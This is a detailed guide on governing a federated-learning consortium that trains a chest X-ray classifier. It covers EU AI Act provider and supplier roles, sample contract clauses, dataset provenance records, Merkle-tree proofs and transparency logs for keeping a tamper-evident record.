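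Woisetschläger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the server operator should be the provider. The GDPR allows organisations to be joint controllers, but the AI Act has no "joint providership". It focuses on the design of the system as a whole and makes one central provider responsible for it. They accept that the server operator would then answer for data it cannot inspect, and they would close this gap with terms that oblige participants to report on their data, supported by cryptographic checks. (They cite the 2021 proposal for the Act, so some of their article numbers differ from those in force.)

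Their answer needs adjusting for this consortium because they assume that the company running the server also offers the finished service. Here the software company runs the server and the device maker sells the product. The definition of a provider depends on whose name the system carries, so the device maker is the provider even though it takes no part in the training. The software company would also become a provider if it offered its own system based on the same model. So would Hospital A if it ran the shared model in its radiology department under its own name, since the definition includes putting a system into service. Selling the classifier under a joint consortium name would be unwise because it would make it unclear which of the five members was the provider.

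Bürgler (2025), in *Federated Learning: a Tangible Solution for GDPR Compliance?*, also holds the provider responsible for the final model, even when only the participants can test it because encryption hides their updates from the server. But he argues that the Act's drafters had centralised training in mind and that Article 10 does not account for data the provider cannot see. He calls for a flexible interpretation and, failing that, suggests that federated learning may need its own legal framework. His criticism of Article 10 is reasonable, but the device maker can't rely on an interpretation that its notified body might reject.

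Hospitals could still take on part of the responsibility. Woisetschläger and colleagues consider this realistic for large institutions with established record-keeping, but not for thousands of phones. Any such division would be contractual. If Hospital C misdescribed its data, the authorities would still turn to the device maker as provider, and whether the device maker could recover its losses from Hospital C would depend on the contract.

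Under the GDPR, the more closely the server operator prescribes how hospitals must handle their training data, the more it looks like a controller, with the hospitals processing data on its behalf. A hospital that wants to remain a controller of its patients' data should therefore approve the training instructions itself and keep a record of its approval.

### Are the hospitals input suppliers?

Article 25(4) does not mention data, so a hospital that only sold a folder of X-rays could argue that it had supplied nothing on the article's list. The consortium's hospitals would have a much weaker case, because in every round each one also trains the model locally and returns an updated version, which is at least a service or a process. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* quotes the recital as covering systems, tools, services, components and processes supplied for purposes that include "model training"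 and "model retraining". It is safest to treat all three hospitals as input suppliers. If that turned out to be wrong, the consortium would have lost very little by signing an agreement it needed anyway.

The consortium can record the result in a schedule to its agreement, along with the events that would require a change. "Deployer" is the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

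| Member | Contribution | Role | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Has the classifier developed and sells it under its own name | Provider | Someone else rebrands or substantially modifies the classifier |
| Software company | Supplies the starting model, runs the server and combines updates | Input supplier | It offers a system based on the model under its own name |
| Hospitals A, B and C during training | Train on their own X-rays and describe their datasets | Input suppliers | One puts the shared model into service under its own name |
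| Any hospital that buys the classifier | Uses it on patients | Deployer | It rebrands or substantially modifies the classifier |

A hospital can both owe information and be entitled to receive it. Hospital A must tell the device maker about the X-rays it trained on, and as a buyer of the product, it is entitled to instructions for use.

### Direct reporting or a chain

Suppose Hospital B paid an outside company to label its X-rays. The device maker needs to know how that company labelled them, but may not know that the company exists. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, compares two ways of getting the information to the provider. With bilateral flows, the labelling company would report directly to the device maker. In a chain, it would report to Hospital B, which would pass the information to the software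 company, which would pass it to the device maker.

Schnurr accepts that the wording of Article 25(4) favours bilateral flows, because it mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers. He prefers the chain because a provider cannot sign an agreement with a company it cannot identify, and that company may not know where its work ends up. He finds some support in Recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider" and could mean that the duty depends on the provider itself having built the input into the system. A chain also uses existing contracts and adapts more easily when a supplier is replaced. He concedes that Article 25(4) barely covers what companies further up the chain owe one another. The chain therefore works only if every supplier passes the obligation on in its own contracts.

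He would further limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier that had a direct contract and had knowingly accepted such a use. Under this reading, if the hospitals signed only with the software company, they would owe the device maker nothing. The software company would have to pass on statements about images it had never seen, and the device maker could not easily question the people who wrote those statements.

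Schnurr's main argument for the chain does not apply to the three hospitals, because everybody knows their names. The device maker should sign contracts directly with the software company and all three hospitals, and rely on the chain only for suppliers further back, such as the labelling company.

### What the provider can ask for

Schnurr argues that a request must be necessary for a specific duty that the provider has under the Act, because suppliers with many customers could otherwise face many speculative requests. The device maker could ask Hospital C for the age distribution of its pneumonia patients, because Article 10 requires representative data, but it could not use Article 25(4) to find out what the hospital paid for its scanners. Schnurr also suggests that a provider should be able to ask for more when an input has more influence on the system's risks. Each hospital supplies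 a third of the training images, so under this test it would find it hard to refuse a detailed question about labelling.

The agreement also has to settle who starts the exchange. Schnurr calls it a push when the supplier volunteers information and a pull when the provider requests it. A push suits facts that the device maker would not know to ask about, such as Hospital A's discovery that a scanner recorded the wrong dates for a month. If the classifier started missing pneumonia in elderly patients, the device maker would need a pull to find out how many such patients each hospital had included. Schnurr recommends combining the two and also sending information back to suppliers. Hospital A may learn that a scanner is faulty only because the device maker reports odd results from that scanner's images.

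For Article 10, Schnurr proposes that suppliers of data may need to disclose:

- the type and general content of the data;
- quality checks, improvements and any correction of bias;
- data governance practices at each stage of the data's life;
- quality measures, records of the dataset's composition, known gaps and the results of bias assessments, where available.

If the supplier used the data to train a model, it should give this information separately for the training, validation and testing datasets where relevant.

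Schnurr offers this only as a starting point, and it is a sensible one. But it does not expressly include the origin of the data or the original purpose of collection, both of which Article 10 requires the device maker to address. Elsewhere he gives data sourcing as an example of information that may be too sensitive to share with the provider, and suggests that it could go to an authority or a trusted third party instead. That would not work well for the consortium, because although an independent reviewer could confirm details that Hospital B wanted to keep secret, the device maker could not write its technical documentation without knowing where the images came from. Schnurr also notes that Article 25(4) gives no stand-alone legal basis for sending the information to anyone other than the provider.

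### The accountability horizon

The CERRE series that includes Schnurr's paper received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. According to the paper, these members bear no responsibility for its contents, and CERRE's rules require academic independence. Still, the paper uses Microsoft as an example, since it builds Copilot on OpenAI's model and hosts other companies' models for customers. Suppliers in that position would benefit from narrower duties.

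Earlier research gives reason to worry about such limits. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can no longer see who else contributed to a system or what they did. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies add to a language model. Several companies in a chain may each add their own, and each sees only what it added. A review of Cobbe and colleagues on the law site Jotwell explains that, as a consequence, often no single organisation can legitimately be held accountable for the result.

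Schnurr cites the same concept as a reason to share information. Yet under his direct-contract rule, the legal duty would extend only about as far along the chain as the provider can see. If the labelling company had mislabelled half of Hospital B's 327 pneumonia images, Article 25(4) would not require it to tell the device maker, because the two have no contract. It would not clearly have to tell Hospital B either, since Hospital B is not the provider, and Hospital B could not pass on errors it didn't know about.

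*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) favours a broader approach that bases responsibility on each organisation's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The labelling company would then have duties whatever contracts it had signed. Schnurr objects that uncertain or excessive duties could keep suppliers out of high-risk fields such as medicine, so patients might lose useful products. Neither side has much evidence about how often information is lost. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that researchers have documented relatively few of the organisational relationships in these chains.

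Schnurr's limit is defensible as a general rule for every web service that an AI system might call, but it is too narrow for training data in a medical device, where a handful of organisations shape what the model learns. The consortium need not wait for legislators to settle this, because each hospital can require its suppliers to answer questions and to let it share the answers.

### Model terms and smart contracts

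Under the amended Article 25, the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, "may" develop voluntary model terms for these agreements. The Act's explanatory text, in DATUREX's *Recital 90*, does not commit the Office to doing so either. Schnurr still described the terms as a possibility in June 2026, and the AI Office does not appear to have issued any since.

Other templates can help with drafting. *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), from the British technology law society SCL, includes a clause on third-party suppliers to providers, but it predates the 2026 amendment. The European Commission (2025) has a working document with clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI, which a public hospital could use when buying the classifier. That document was not designed for agreements between a provider and its suppliers, and according to its disclaimer it is not an official position.

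If the consortium automates part of its agreement on the ledger, it must also consider Article 36 of the Data Act (Regulation (EU) 2023/2854). According to Taylor Wessing, the article covers vendors of applications that use smart contracts to carry out a data-sharing agreement, and anyone whose business involves deploying such contracts for others. The smart contracts must have robust access controls, include a safe way to stop or interrupt them, and be consistent with the agreement they carry out. The vendor must also arrange for the transactions and code to be archived. Article 36 only regulates smart contracts that people choose to use, although *The persistence of the opposites* (Comegna, 2025) describes the Data Act as requiring them for sharing data from connected devices.

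The rule still stands, although the Commission has proposed deleting it through the Digital Omnibus on data and privacy law, which is separate from the AI amendment adopted in July 2026. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) lists the Commission's reasons: key terms lack clear definitions, harmonised standards do not exist, and a mechanism for stopping a contract may be incompatible with a public blockchain that nobody can alter. In it, the rapporteur Brando Benifei opposes the deletion because it would remove minimum safeguards for security and control.

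In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the groups in Parliament were still far apart on the package. Member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White described this in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* as a mandate for negotiations with Parliament. Article 36 therefore remains law until the two sides agree on a change and that change takes effect.

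Whether Article 36 applies to the consortium depends on what its smart contract does. Recording hashes has little to do with carrying out a data-sharing agreement, but releasing Hospital B's dataset description to the device maker when certain conditions are met comes much closer. The software company can prepare for either case by adding a function that stops new entries and keeps existing ones. This is easier on a permissioned ledger, whose members can agree in advance who may use the function.

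### Sample clauses for the consortium

The agreement should state each duty in full instead of referring to Article 25, because the Commission may limit that article for medical devices, and the pending reform of device law could remove the article's direct effect. The time limits below are examples, not statutory periods, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording.

1. The device maker is the provider of the classifier. The software company and Hospitals A, B and C are its input suppliers. No other member may sell the classifier or put the shared model into service under its own name without the device maker's written consent.
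2. Before the first training round, each hospital gives the device maker a signed description of its dataset. It covers the origin of the images, the dates and original purpose of collection, the number of images in each diagnostic group, the source of the labels, all preparation steps, quality checks, known gaps and the results of any bias assessment.
3. Each hospital identifies its legal basis for using the images in training and keeps the supporting documents. The members list who acts as controller for each processing step.
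4. The software company gives the device maker the source, version and licence of the starting model, a list of the hospitals that took part in each round, and all test results.
5. A hospital that uses an outside company to collect, label or prepare images obtains the information in clause 2 from that company in writing. It passes this on to the device maker and identifies the company.
6. A member that discovers an error in its data, a change to its dataset or a problem with its right to use the images informs the device maker and the software company within five working days. If the error could harm patients, it does so within 24 hours.
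7. The device maker may request further information if it names the legal duty for which it needs the answer. The supplier replies within 20 working days or explains in writing why it refuses.
8. Each hospital allows the notified body to examine its training, validation and testing images, on site or through a secure connection, when the assessment requires it.
9. A supplier may show trade secrets to an independent reviewer chosen by both parties instead of the device maker. It may not withhold the origin or original purpose of the data in this way.
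10. The device maker informs the relevant supplier when it traces a fault in the classifier to that supplier's data, model or software.
11. Each member keeps its descriptions and supporting documents until ten years after the device maker sells the last classifier. A member that leaves the consortium first gives the device maker copies of everything it owes under this agreement.
12. If a smart contract and this agreement conflict, this agreement prevails. The software company archives the smart contract's code and stops new entries if three of the five members request it.
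13. If a hospital cannot or will not provide required information, the software company excludes it from further training rounds. The device maker then decides whether the consortium must retrain the model without that hospital's data, and the hospital pays for the retraining if it gave false information knowingly or through negligence.

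## What to record about each dataset and model

Under the sample agreement, each of the three hospitals describes its dataset before training starts. The members also need one record that links the datasets and models, because even good descriptions don't show which version of which dataset went into which model. They should decide what links and fields the record will contain, and in how much detail, before the first training round, because much of this information is hard to reconstruct later.

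### A graph of datasets, operations and models

Lüthi and colleagues store provenance as a graph, a set of items joined by links. An item can be a dataset, a model or an operation, which is any program that can be run on them. Each new item lists its parents, the items it came from, and the system also stores links from parents to children. No item can be its own ancestor, so a search back through the parents always ends. A smart contract or a spreadsheet can hold such a graph.

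In the consortium's graph, Hospital B first registers the 5,305 X-rays as exported from its image archive. A program removes the names and resizes the images, producing a new dataset whose parents are the export and the program. Hospitals A and C each register the same three kinds of item. The software company adds a starting model, a training program and an averaging program.

In round 1, Hospital B's local model has three parents: its prepared dataset, the starting model and the training program. The shared model has four parents: the three local models and the averaging program. Each later round repeats this pattern, with the previous round's shared model replacing the starting model. After ten rounds, the graph has 52 items and 136 links, and 40 of the items are models produced during the rounds.

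The members will need to search the record in both directions, and a system that handles one direction well may handle the other badly. Barclay, Preece and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment*, borrow the terms for these searches from food supply chains. Tracing works back from a product to its origins, and tracking works forward from an ingredient to every product that contains it.

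Tracking is rather imprecise in federated learning. If Hospital B finds mislabelled images in its dataset, the graph links that dataset to 38 of the 40 models, because from round 2 onwards even A and C train a shared model that B contributed to. Only the local models that A and C produced in round 1 are unaffected. The links don't show how much B's images influenced each of the 38.

### The same graph in W3C PROV terms

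The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general vocabulary for provenance. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, an activity as something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, and an agent as something that bears some responsibility for an entity or activity. An activity is one particular run of an operation, which is a program that exists whether or not anybody runs it.

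| In the consortium | Lüthi and colleagues | PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital B's prepared X-rays | Dataset | Entity |
| The training program | Operation | Entity that serves as a plan |
| Hospital B's training run in round 3 | No separate item | Activity |
| The local model from that run | Model | Entity that the activity generated |
| Hospital B | Maintainer of its items | Agent |
| A company that labels images for Hospital B | No separate term | Agent acting on Hospital B's behalf |

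PROV is the better vocabulary for recording responsibility. In PROV, an agent keeps some responsibility for what others do on its behalf, which fits Hospital B and its labelling company well. PROV can also represent a run that crashed and produced nothing. The consortium can still keep the simpler graph if each model's entry includes the date, settings and operator of the run that produced it. PROV is meant as a common format for records from different systems, so the members can convert theirs later.

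Records in either vocabulary don't prove that a parent influenced its child. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Lüthi and colleagues treat a parent link as showing only potential use. If Hospital C's program skips 200 unreadable files, the link to its 5,305-image dataset is the same as if it had processed every file. Each local model's entry should therefore give the number of images the program processed.

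### Fields for the legal questions

The links show that an export became a training dataset, but not whether Hospital B was allowed to use it that way. Each dataset needs fields to record that permission. The example entries below are invented.

| Field | Hospital B's entry | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hospital B's own radiology archive | Where the images came from |
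| Collection dates | X-rays taken January 2021 to June 2026; exported 11 January 2027 | Whether they are recent enough, and which consent form was in use |
| Legal basis | Explicit consent to research and product development, form version 3 | Whether the hospital could use patients' data |
| Licence or contract | Consortium agreement; commercial training allowed | Whether the device maker can sell the result |
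| Original purpose | Diagnosis | Whether training is a new purpose |
| Processing steps | Names removed and images resized with version 2.3 of the preparation program | What the model really learned from |
| Known gaps | No patients under 18; only 327 pneumonia images | Where the classifier may perform badly |
| Responsible person | Head of radiology data | Whom to ask |
| Version | 1.0, no earlier version | Which state of the data a model used |

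Legal basis and licence need separate fields because a licence, which comes from whoever holds rights in the images, can't replace the legal basis that the GDPR requires for personal data. For health data, the GDPR also requires a separate condition, such as explicit consent. The legal basis field should record where the hospital obtained consent and which form it used. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites the case of Everalbum, which trained a facial recognition tool on its users' photos. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to delete its algorithms, partly because it couldn't show in which states it had obtained valid consent.

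Every child dataset should also carry its parent's licence terms or point to them. Barclay and colleagues describe a system trained to recognise congestion from Transport for London's traffic images, which came with an open data licence. The developers cropped out logos, flipped copies of some images to get more examples and had people label the scenes. They ended up with a modified dataset, a set of labels and a model, all reusable elsewhere. The original licence may restrict each of these, but its terms easily become "detached" when somebody passes on only the new asset.

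A hospital that has looked for gaps and found none should write "none found" and the date, because a blank field could also mean that nobody looked. It should identify the responsible person by job title rather than by name, because a title is more likely to stay correct when staff change.

A model's entry needs its parents, its round number, a hash of its parameters, the training settings and its test results. The members must also keep the model file itself. Lüthi and colleagues point out that many training programs give slightly different results each time they run, so an auditor who repeated round 3 could get a different hash even if everyone was honest.

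### Datasheets and provenance standards

A datasheet describes a dataset's collection, contents, uses and limitations, and is modelled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components. A model card is the equivalent document for a model. Both leave room for explanations that are hard to fit into a form, such as why Hospital B has so few pneumonia images.

The weakness of datasheets and model cards is that people write them by hand and structure them as they like. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) criticises the cards that AI companies publish for this. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) adds that datasheets and model cards contain no auditable links from a particular contribution to later changes in a system. The documents Mushkani examined from four urban-planning AI projects were mostly narrative, which was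 rarely carried over from one version of the model to the next. Four projects are a small sample, but a hospital's datasheet would have the same problem unless somebody linked it to an item in the graph.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, developed standard fields that software can read. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists eight categories: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. These cover permissions well, but there is no field for known gaps or for the original purpose of collection. The intended use field can't replace the latter, because Hospital B collected its images for diagnosis but would list their intended use as training.

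The Alliance's definition of lineage is also narrow. CMSWire gives it as identifiers or pointers to the metadata of the data that make up the current dataset. These link a dataset to its parents but don't identify the program that turned one into the other. CMS Critic describes a case study in which IBM improved its data quality and spent less time clearing datasets for training. However, this evidence comes from a supporter, since IBM helped propose the committee that now develops the standard.

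That committee is part of OASIS, an organisation for open technical standards. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the first draft, dated 7 May, to public comment until 12 June. No final version appears to have followed. A separate international standard on data provenance, ISO/IEC 5181, had reached its final draft by July, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5181* (2026).

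### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, which security teams use to find every product that contains a faulty one. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. The G7 (2026) set out its minimum contents on 12 May, following a more general paper from June 2025. According to Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*, the part on datasets covers provenance, content, statistical properties, sensitivity, licences and the tools used to create or modify the data.

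This is guidance, and it will probably change as AI develops, according to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency. It is different from CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which US and partner agencies published on 29 July for software in general.

Companies usually write such a bill in one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has a profile for datasets that covers their preparation, characteristics and means of access. SPDX's *Dataset* requires exactly one declared and one concluded licence for each dataset. The declared licence is the one the supplier states, and the concluded licence is the one the bill's author believes applies after checking. Keeping both is a good idea for any consortium because published licence labels are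 often wrong or incomplete.

SPDX 3.1 will add more on provenance and the EU AI Act and raise the number of relationship types from 59 to 76, according to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026). SPDX released a first candidate for testing on 26 January but had announced no final version by 12 October (*News & Announcements*, 2026). Bennet, who co-chairs the group for these profiles, expected a second release candidate before the final version.

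CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation. Version 1.5 introduced "formulation", a description of how a system was built, trained or deployed, which is close to the operations in the graph. According to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Specification* (2025), the current version is 1.7, published on 10 December 2025. CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expects Ecma's approval in December. Version 2.0 would let a company list the purposes for which a product uses personal data and the legal basis for each, which is closer to what the hospitals need than anything in a conventional list of components.

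Since so much is still in draft, the consortium shouldn't wait for one standard to prevail. It can record the nine fields above as structured data, attach a datasheet for the explanations, and export to SPDX or CycloneDX when a customer requests a bill of materials. Programs can generate and sign these bills automatically.

### How much detail to record

Barclay and colleagues borrow another distinction from manufacturing. A bill of materials for a machine might specify six M6 bolts, while a bill of lots identifies the batch those bolts came from. An entry such as "chest X-rays from Hospital B" belongs in a bill of materials. To investigate a fault, the device maker needs the bill of lots, which records the dataset's version (1.0), the number of images (5,305) and a hash that identifies exactly which images were included.

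The records can be more detailed. OASIS's *Call for Participation* describes tags for single databases, tables and columns. Hospital B might want to note that one column in the spreadsheet of diagnoses accompanying its X-rays came from a billing system. The hospital could also log each use of each image, but with three passes in each of ten rounds, that makes 159,150 lines, and one sentence ("all images, three passes per round") would hold the same information.

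A hash of the whole archive is too coarse, because a patient may ask about one X-ray and a fault may come from 40 bad ones. A Merkle tree can identify individual images with one item in the graph and one short value. Giving every image its own item would be equally precise, but it would add 15,915 items across the three hospitals. It would also exceed a limit in the system that Lüthi and colleagues built, where an item can have only about 1,200 parents, so Hospital B would have to split its images among at least five intermediate datasets.

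### A Merkle tree over 5,305 images

Hospital B's program hashes every image, which gives 5,305 values of 32 bytes each. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. Since 5,305 is odd, it pairs the last hash with an agreed filler value, and the result is 2,653 new hashes. The program does the same with these to get 1,327, then 664, and continues until a single value is left. This takes 13 levels, because twelve doublings would cover only 4,096 images and thirteen cover 8,192:

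$$2^{12} = 4{,}096 < 5{,}305 \le 8{,}192 = 2^{13}$$

The single value at the top goes into the dataset's entry. If an auditor has a copy of image 3 and wants to know whether it was in the dataset, Hospital B sends 13 hashes. The lowest is the hash of image 4, and the next covers images 1 and 2. The others cover images 5 to 8, 9 to 16, 17 to 32 and so on, up to one that covers image 4,097 to the end.

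The auditor hashes image 3, joins the result with the hash of image 4 and hashes the pair. That gives the value for images 3 and 4, which the auditor joins with the value for images 1 and 2, and so on upwards. If the thirteenth result equals the top value in the record, image 3 was in the dataset at that position. The whole proof takes

$$13 \times 32 = 416 \text{ bytes}$$

Hospital B could instead send the auditor the full list of image hashes. At 169,760 bytes, the list is about 400 times the size of the proof but still tiny, so the saving hardly matters at this scale. (With a billion images, the list would be 32 gigabytes and the proof 960 bytes.) The better reason to use the tree is privacy, because the auditor receives the individual hash of only one other image. Anyone with the full list and a copy of a patient's X-ray can test whether that patient is in the dataset, unless the hospital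 mixed a secret random value into each hash.

The top value commits Hospital B to the exact bytes of every image and to their order. If someone edits one pixel or swaps two different images, the value changes. But it doesn't cover anything the program left out of the hashes. If the program hashed only the image files, Hospital B could relabel all 327 pneumonia images as normal and the top value would stay the same. Each bottom hash should therefore cover both an image and its diagnosis. Before hashing, the program should also put one marker byte in front of each image and a different one in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an image.

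The hospital can also prove that an image was not in the dataset, provided it sorted the images by hash before building the tree. It shows two neighbouring entries, one with a lower hash than the image in question and one with a higher hash. An auditor has to check the sorting once against the full list. The proof covers only that exact file, not a re-saved copy.

### Fixed formats and new versions

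Two people who build a hash tree from the same images will get different top values unless they first agree on how to build it. Hospitals usually store X-rays in DICOM, a format that keeps patient and scanner information in the same file as the picture, so removing a name changes the file's hash. The members should specify the file format, whether to hash files before or after preparation, the sorting order and the filler value.

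The hash of a ZIP file is an unreliable identifier, because two ZIPs of identical images can have different hashes. A ZIP stores the time at which each file last changed, and different programs compress differently. Lüthi and colleagues suggest packing an asset with many files into a ZIP and using its hash as the identifier, but a hash tree built from the files themselves avoids this problem.

The descriptive fields have a similar problem, because software may write the same fields in a different order, which produces different bytes. A canonical serialization, a single agreed way of writing a record as bytes, solves this. ISO/IEC DIS 5962, the draft international standard for SPDX 3, includes one.

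Datasets also change. Suppose a patient withdraws consent after round 4 and Hospital B removes her two X-rays. The hospital registers version 1.1 with 5,303 images, a new top value, the date and the reason, and names version 1.0 as the parent. In PROV, this is a revision. The entries for rounds 1 to 4 must keep pointing to version 1.0, because those models were trained on her images. The entries for rounds 5 to 10 point to version 1.1.

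If Hospital B puts the filler value in the two empty places, every other image keeps its position and at most 25 of the higher hashes change. Someone with both trees can then find the difference by starting at the top and following only the branches that don't match, which a single hash of the archive would not allow.

The hash can also serve as the version's identifier. *prov*, a package for the statistics language R, supports workflows that name each file after the SHA-256 hash of its contents. According to its documentation, people soon lose track of which file is which, so the package adds a descriptive record. The consortium likewise needs both a version number that is easy to say aloud and a hash to settle disputes about which version is meant.

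### Typical errors

The worst error is to hash something other than the file's contents, because the record still looks sound. A hash of the file name "B_0003.dcm" stays the same when someone replaces the image inside. Hashing the size and timestamp, as Lo and colleagues do, is little better. A reviewer can check whether a hash covers the image in a minute by changing one pixel in an uncompressed copy, keeping its name and size, and seeing whether the hash changes.

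Preprocessing goes unrecorded mostly because people don't think of it as a step. Hospital C's software might drop 40 blurred images or invert black and white when it loads the files, and the record would still describe the 5,305 images in the folder. If the other hospitals don't do the same, the shared model learns from images that differ for no medical reason. The loading program therefore belongs in the graph as an operation, with its own version and hash.

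Versions go unrecorded when an entry points to a folder called "latest" or "final", or when a company writes new records only for software releases. A hospital can correct 200 diagnoses without anyone changing the software, so any change to the images or labels should trigger a new version.

Free text causes the most trouble in the licence field. If one member writes "Creative Commons" and another writes "CC, research ok", a program can't determine whether the device maker may sell a model trained on those images. SPDX's standard identifiers for common licences distinguish CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use, from CC-BY-NC-4.0, which doesn't. The hospitals' own agreement isn't on any public list, so the members should give it an identifier, such as "Consortium-Data-Agreement-1.0", and store a hash of the signed text next to it.

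## Choosing between a database, a transparency log and a ledger

After ten training rounds, the consortium's graph has 52 items, few enough for a small spreadsheet. Deciding who should keep it is harder, because any member might later want to change the record. If the classifier misses pneumonia cases in 2030, Hospital B may wish it had declared more gaps in its data, and the software company may wish its list of participants for round 7 were shorter. A distributed ledger makes such changes difficult, but simpler arrangements can provide much of the same protection.

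### Five ways to keep the record

| Arrangement | Who could rewrite history | Who would notice | Who pays | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed database run by one member | The operator, by deleting or reordering entries | Members who kept their own copies | The operator | The operator, under a contract |
| Transparency log with outside witnesses | The operator, if enough witnesses help | Honest witnesses, and anyone who kept an earlier top hash | The operator; each witness runs a small server | The operator sets the rules for entries; readers choose which witnesses to rely on |
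| Permissioned ledger | The members, acting together | A member who refused to take part; outsiders only if they kept an earlier copy or hash | Every member that runs a node | The members, under their agreement |
| Public chain | Whoever controls most of the network's computing power or stake, or developers and node operators who adopt a changed version | Anyone who runs a node | Whoever submits an entry, through a fee | People outside the consortium |
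| Private record with a published top hash | The operator, for entries since the last publication | Anyone who has both the entries and the published hash | The operator, plus a small cost per publication | The operator, under a contract |

In a signed database, each member signs its own entries and one member, say the software company, stores them. The company can't reword Hospital B's description, but it can delete the description or leave it out of the copy it gives the notified body. Wüst and Gervais point out in *Do you need a Blockchain?* that people who consult a central system may see entirely different versions of it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the same problem with software downloads, where a user who checks a download against a central database is trusting the database instead of the download.

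Publishing a top hash is the cheapest improvement. Once a month, the software company builds a Merkle tree over all the entries and publishes the top hash in a newspaper, on a public chain or through a time-stamping service. This fixes the entries made so far, but an entry made on 3 March can still be altered until the end of the month. The members also have to agree in advance where the hash will appear. Otherwise, the company could publish hashes of two versions and later point to whichever suited it.

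A public chain is the hardest of the five for the consortium's own members to rewrite. But every entry costs a fee, anyone can read it, and nobody in the consortium could remove it if it turned out to contain personal data. Speed matters less than the literature suggests. Wüst and Gervais put Bitcoin at about seven transactions per second and Visa's peak rate at more than 50,000, but the consortium needs only 52 entries for the whole project.

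### How a transparency log exposes changes

A transparency log is a Merkle tree that grows only at its right-hand end. Each time it grows, the operator signs the new top hash together with the number of entries. Anyone who holds a signed top hash can ask for two kinds of proof.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. It works like the proof for a single X-ray, but the items at the bottom of the tree are the consortium's entries. With 52 entries, the proof needs at most six hashes, or 192 bytes. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, sets out a standard format for sending the proof, called a receipt. It contains the size of the log, the entry's position, the hashes and the operator's signature. Hospital B can store the receipt next to its dataset description. An auditor who has the operator's public key can check it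 years later without contacting the operator, even if the software company has closed.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the first three entries are the hospitals' image exports, with hashes $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $H(x,y)$ is the hash of two values joined together, the top hash is

$$T_3 = H(H(a,b),\,c)$$

The software company then registers the starting model, whose entry has the hash $d$, and the top hash becomes

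$$T_4 = H(H(a,b),\,H(c,d))$$

Hospital A saved $T_3$ and wants to check whether the first three entries have changed since. The company sends it $H(a,b)$, $c$ and $d$. Hospital A hashes the first two together and checks that the result matches its saved $T_3$. It then hashes $c$ with $d$, hashes $H(a,b)$ with the result, and checks that this gives the new $T_4$. If the company had altered Hospital B's entry, $H(a,b)$ would have changed, and no set of values could produce both results. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains the idea with the same step from three records to four.

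The proof stays small as the log grows. The consortium registers 12 items before training and has 52 by the end. Five hashes (160 bytes) are enough to connect the two versions of the log. In an example by Steele and colleagues, a log grows from 20 entries to 104 and the proof needs six hashes.

Neither proof stops the operator from keeping two logs and showing them to different parties, which the standards call equivocation. The software company could show Hospital A a log with B's original description and show the notified body another with an altered version. Both would receive valid proofs, because each party compares the new top hash only with those it has already seen.

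Witnesses make equivocation much harder. A witness is an outside organisation that remembers the last top hash it saw, asks for a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and signs the new top hash only if the proof is valid. Suppose there are three witnesses and the notified body accepts only top hashes that two of them have signed. To maintain two versions of the log, the company would need two signatures on each, so at least one witness would have to sign both. Witnesses handle only hashes, so a university could serve as one without reading any entries. A public chain can also serve as a witness, as in *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*.

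Someone still has to check the log's entries. If a thief registers a false dataset description with Hospital B's stolen key, the log will preserve it and every witness will sign. Trail of Bits warns that the security benefit falls greatly when nobody monitors new entries. Hospital B should therefore run a program that alerts it to any entry made in its name. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking the operator from checking the entries, and observes that people often do some of the checks and believe they have done them all.

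The checking software can fail too. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a widely available checking library. A user could require confirmation from several logs, but the library counted confirmations without checking that they came from different logs, so a single compromised log could satisfy the requirement. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw.

### Sigstore and SCITT

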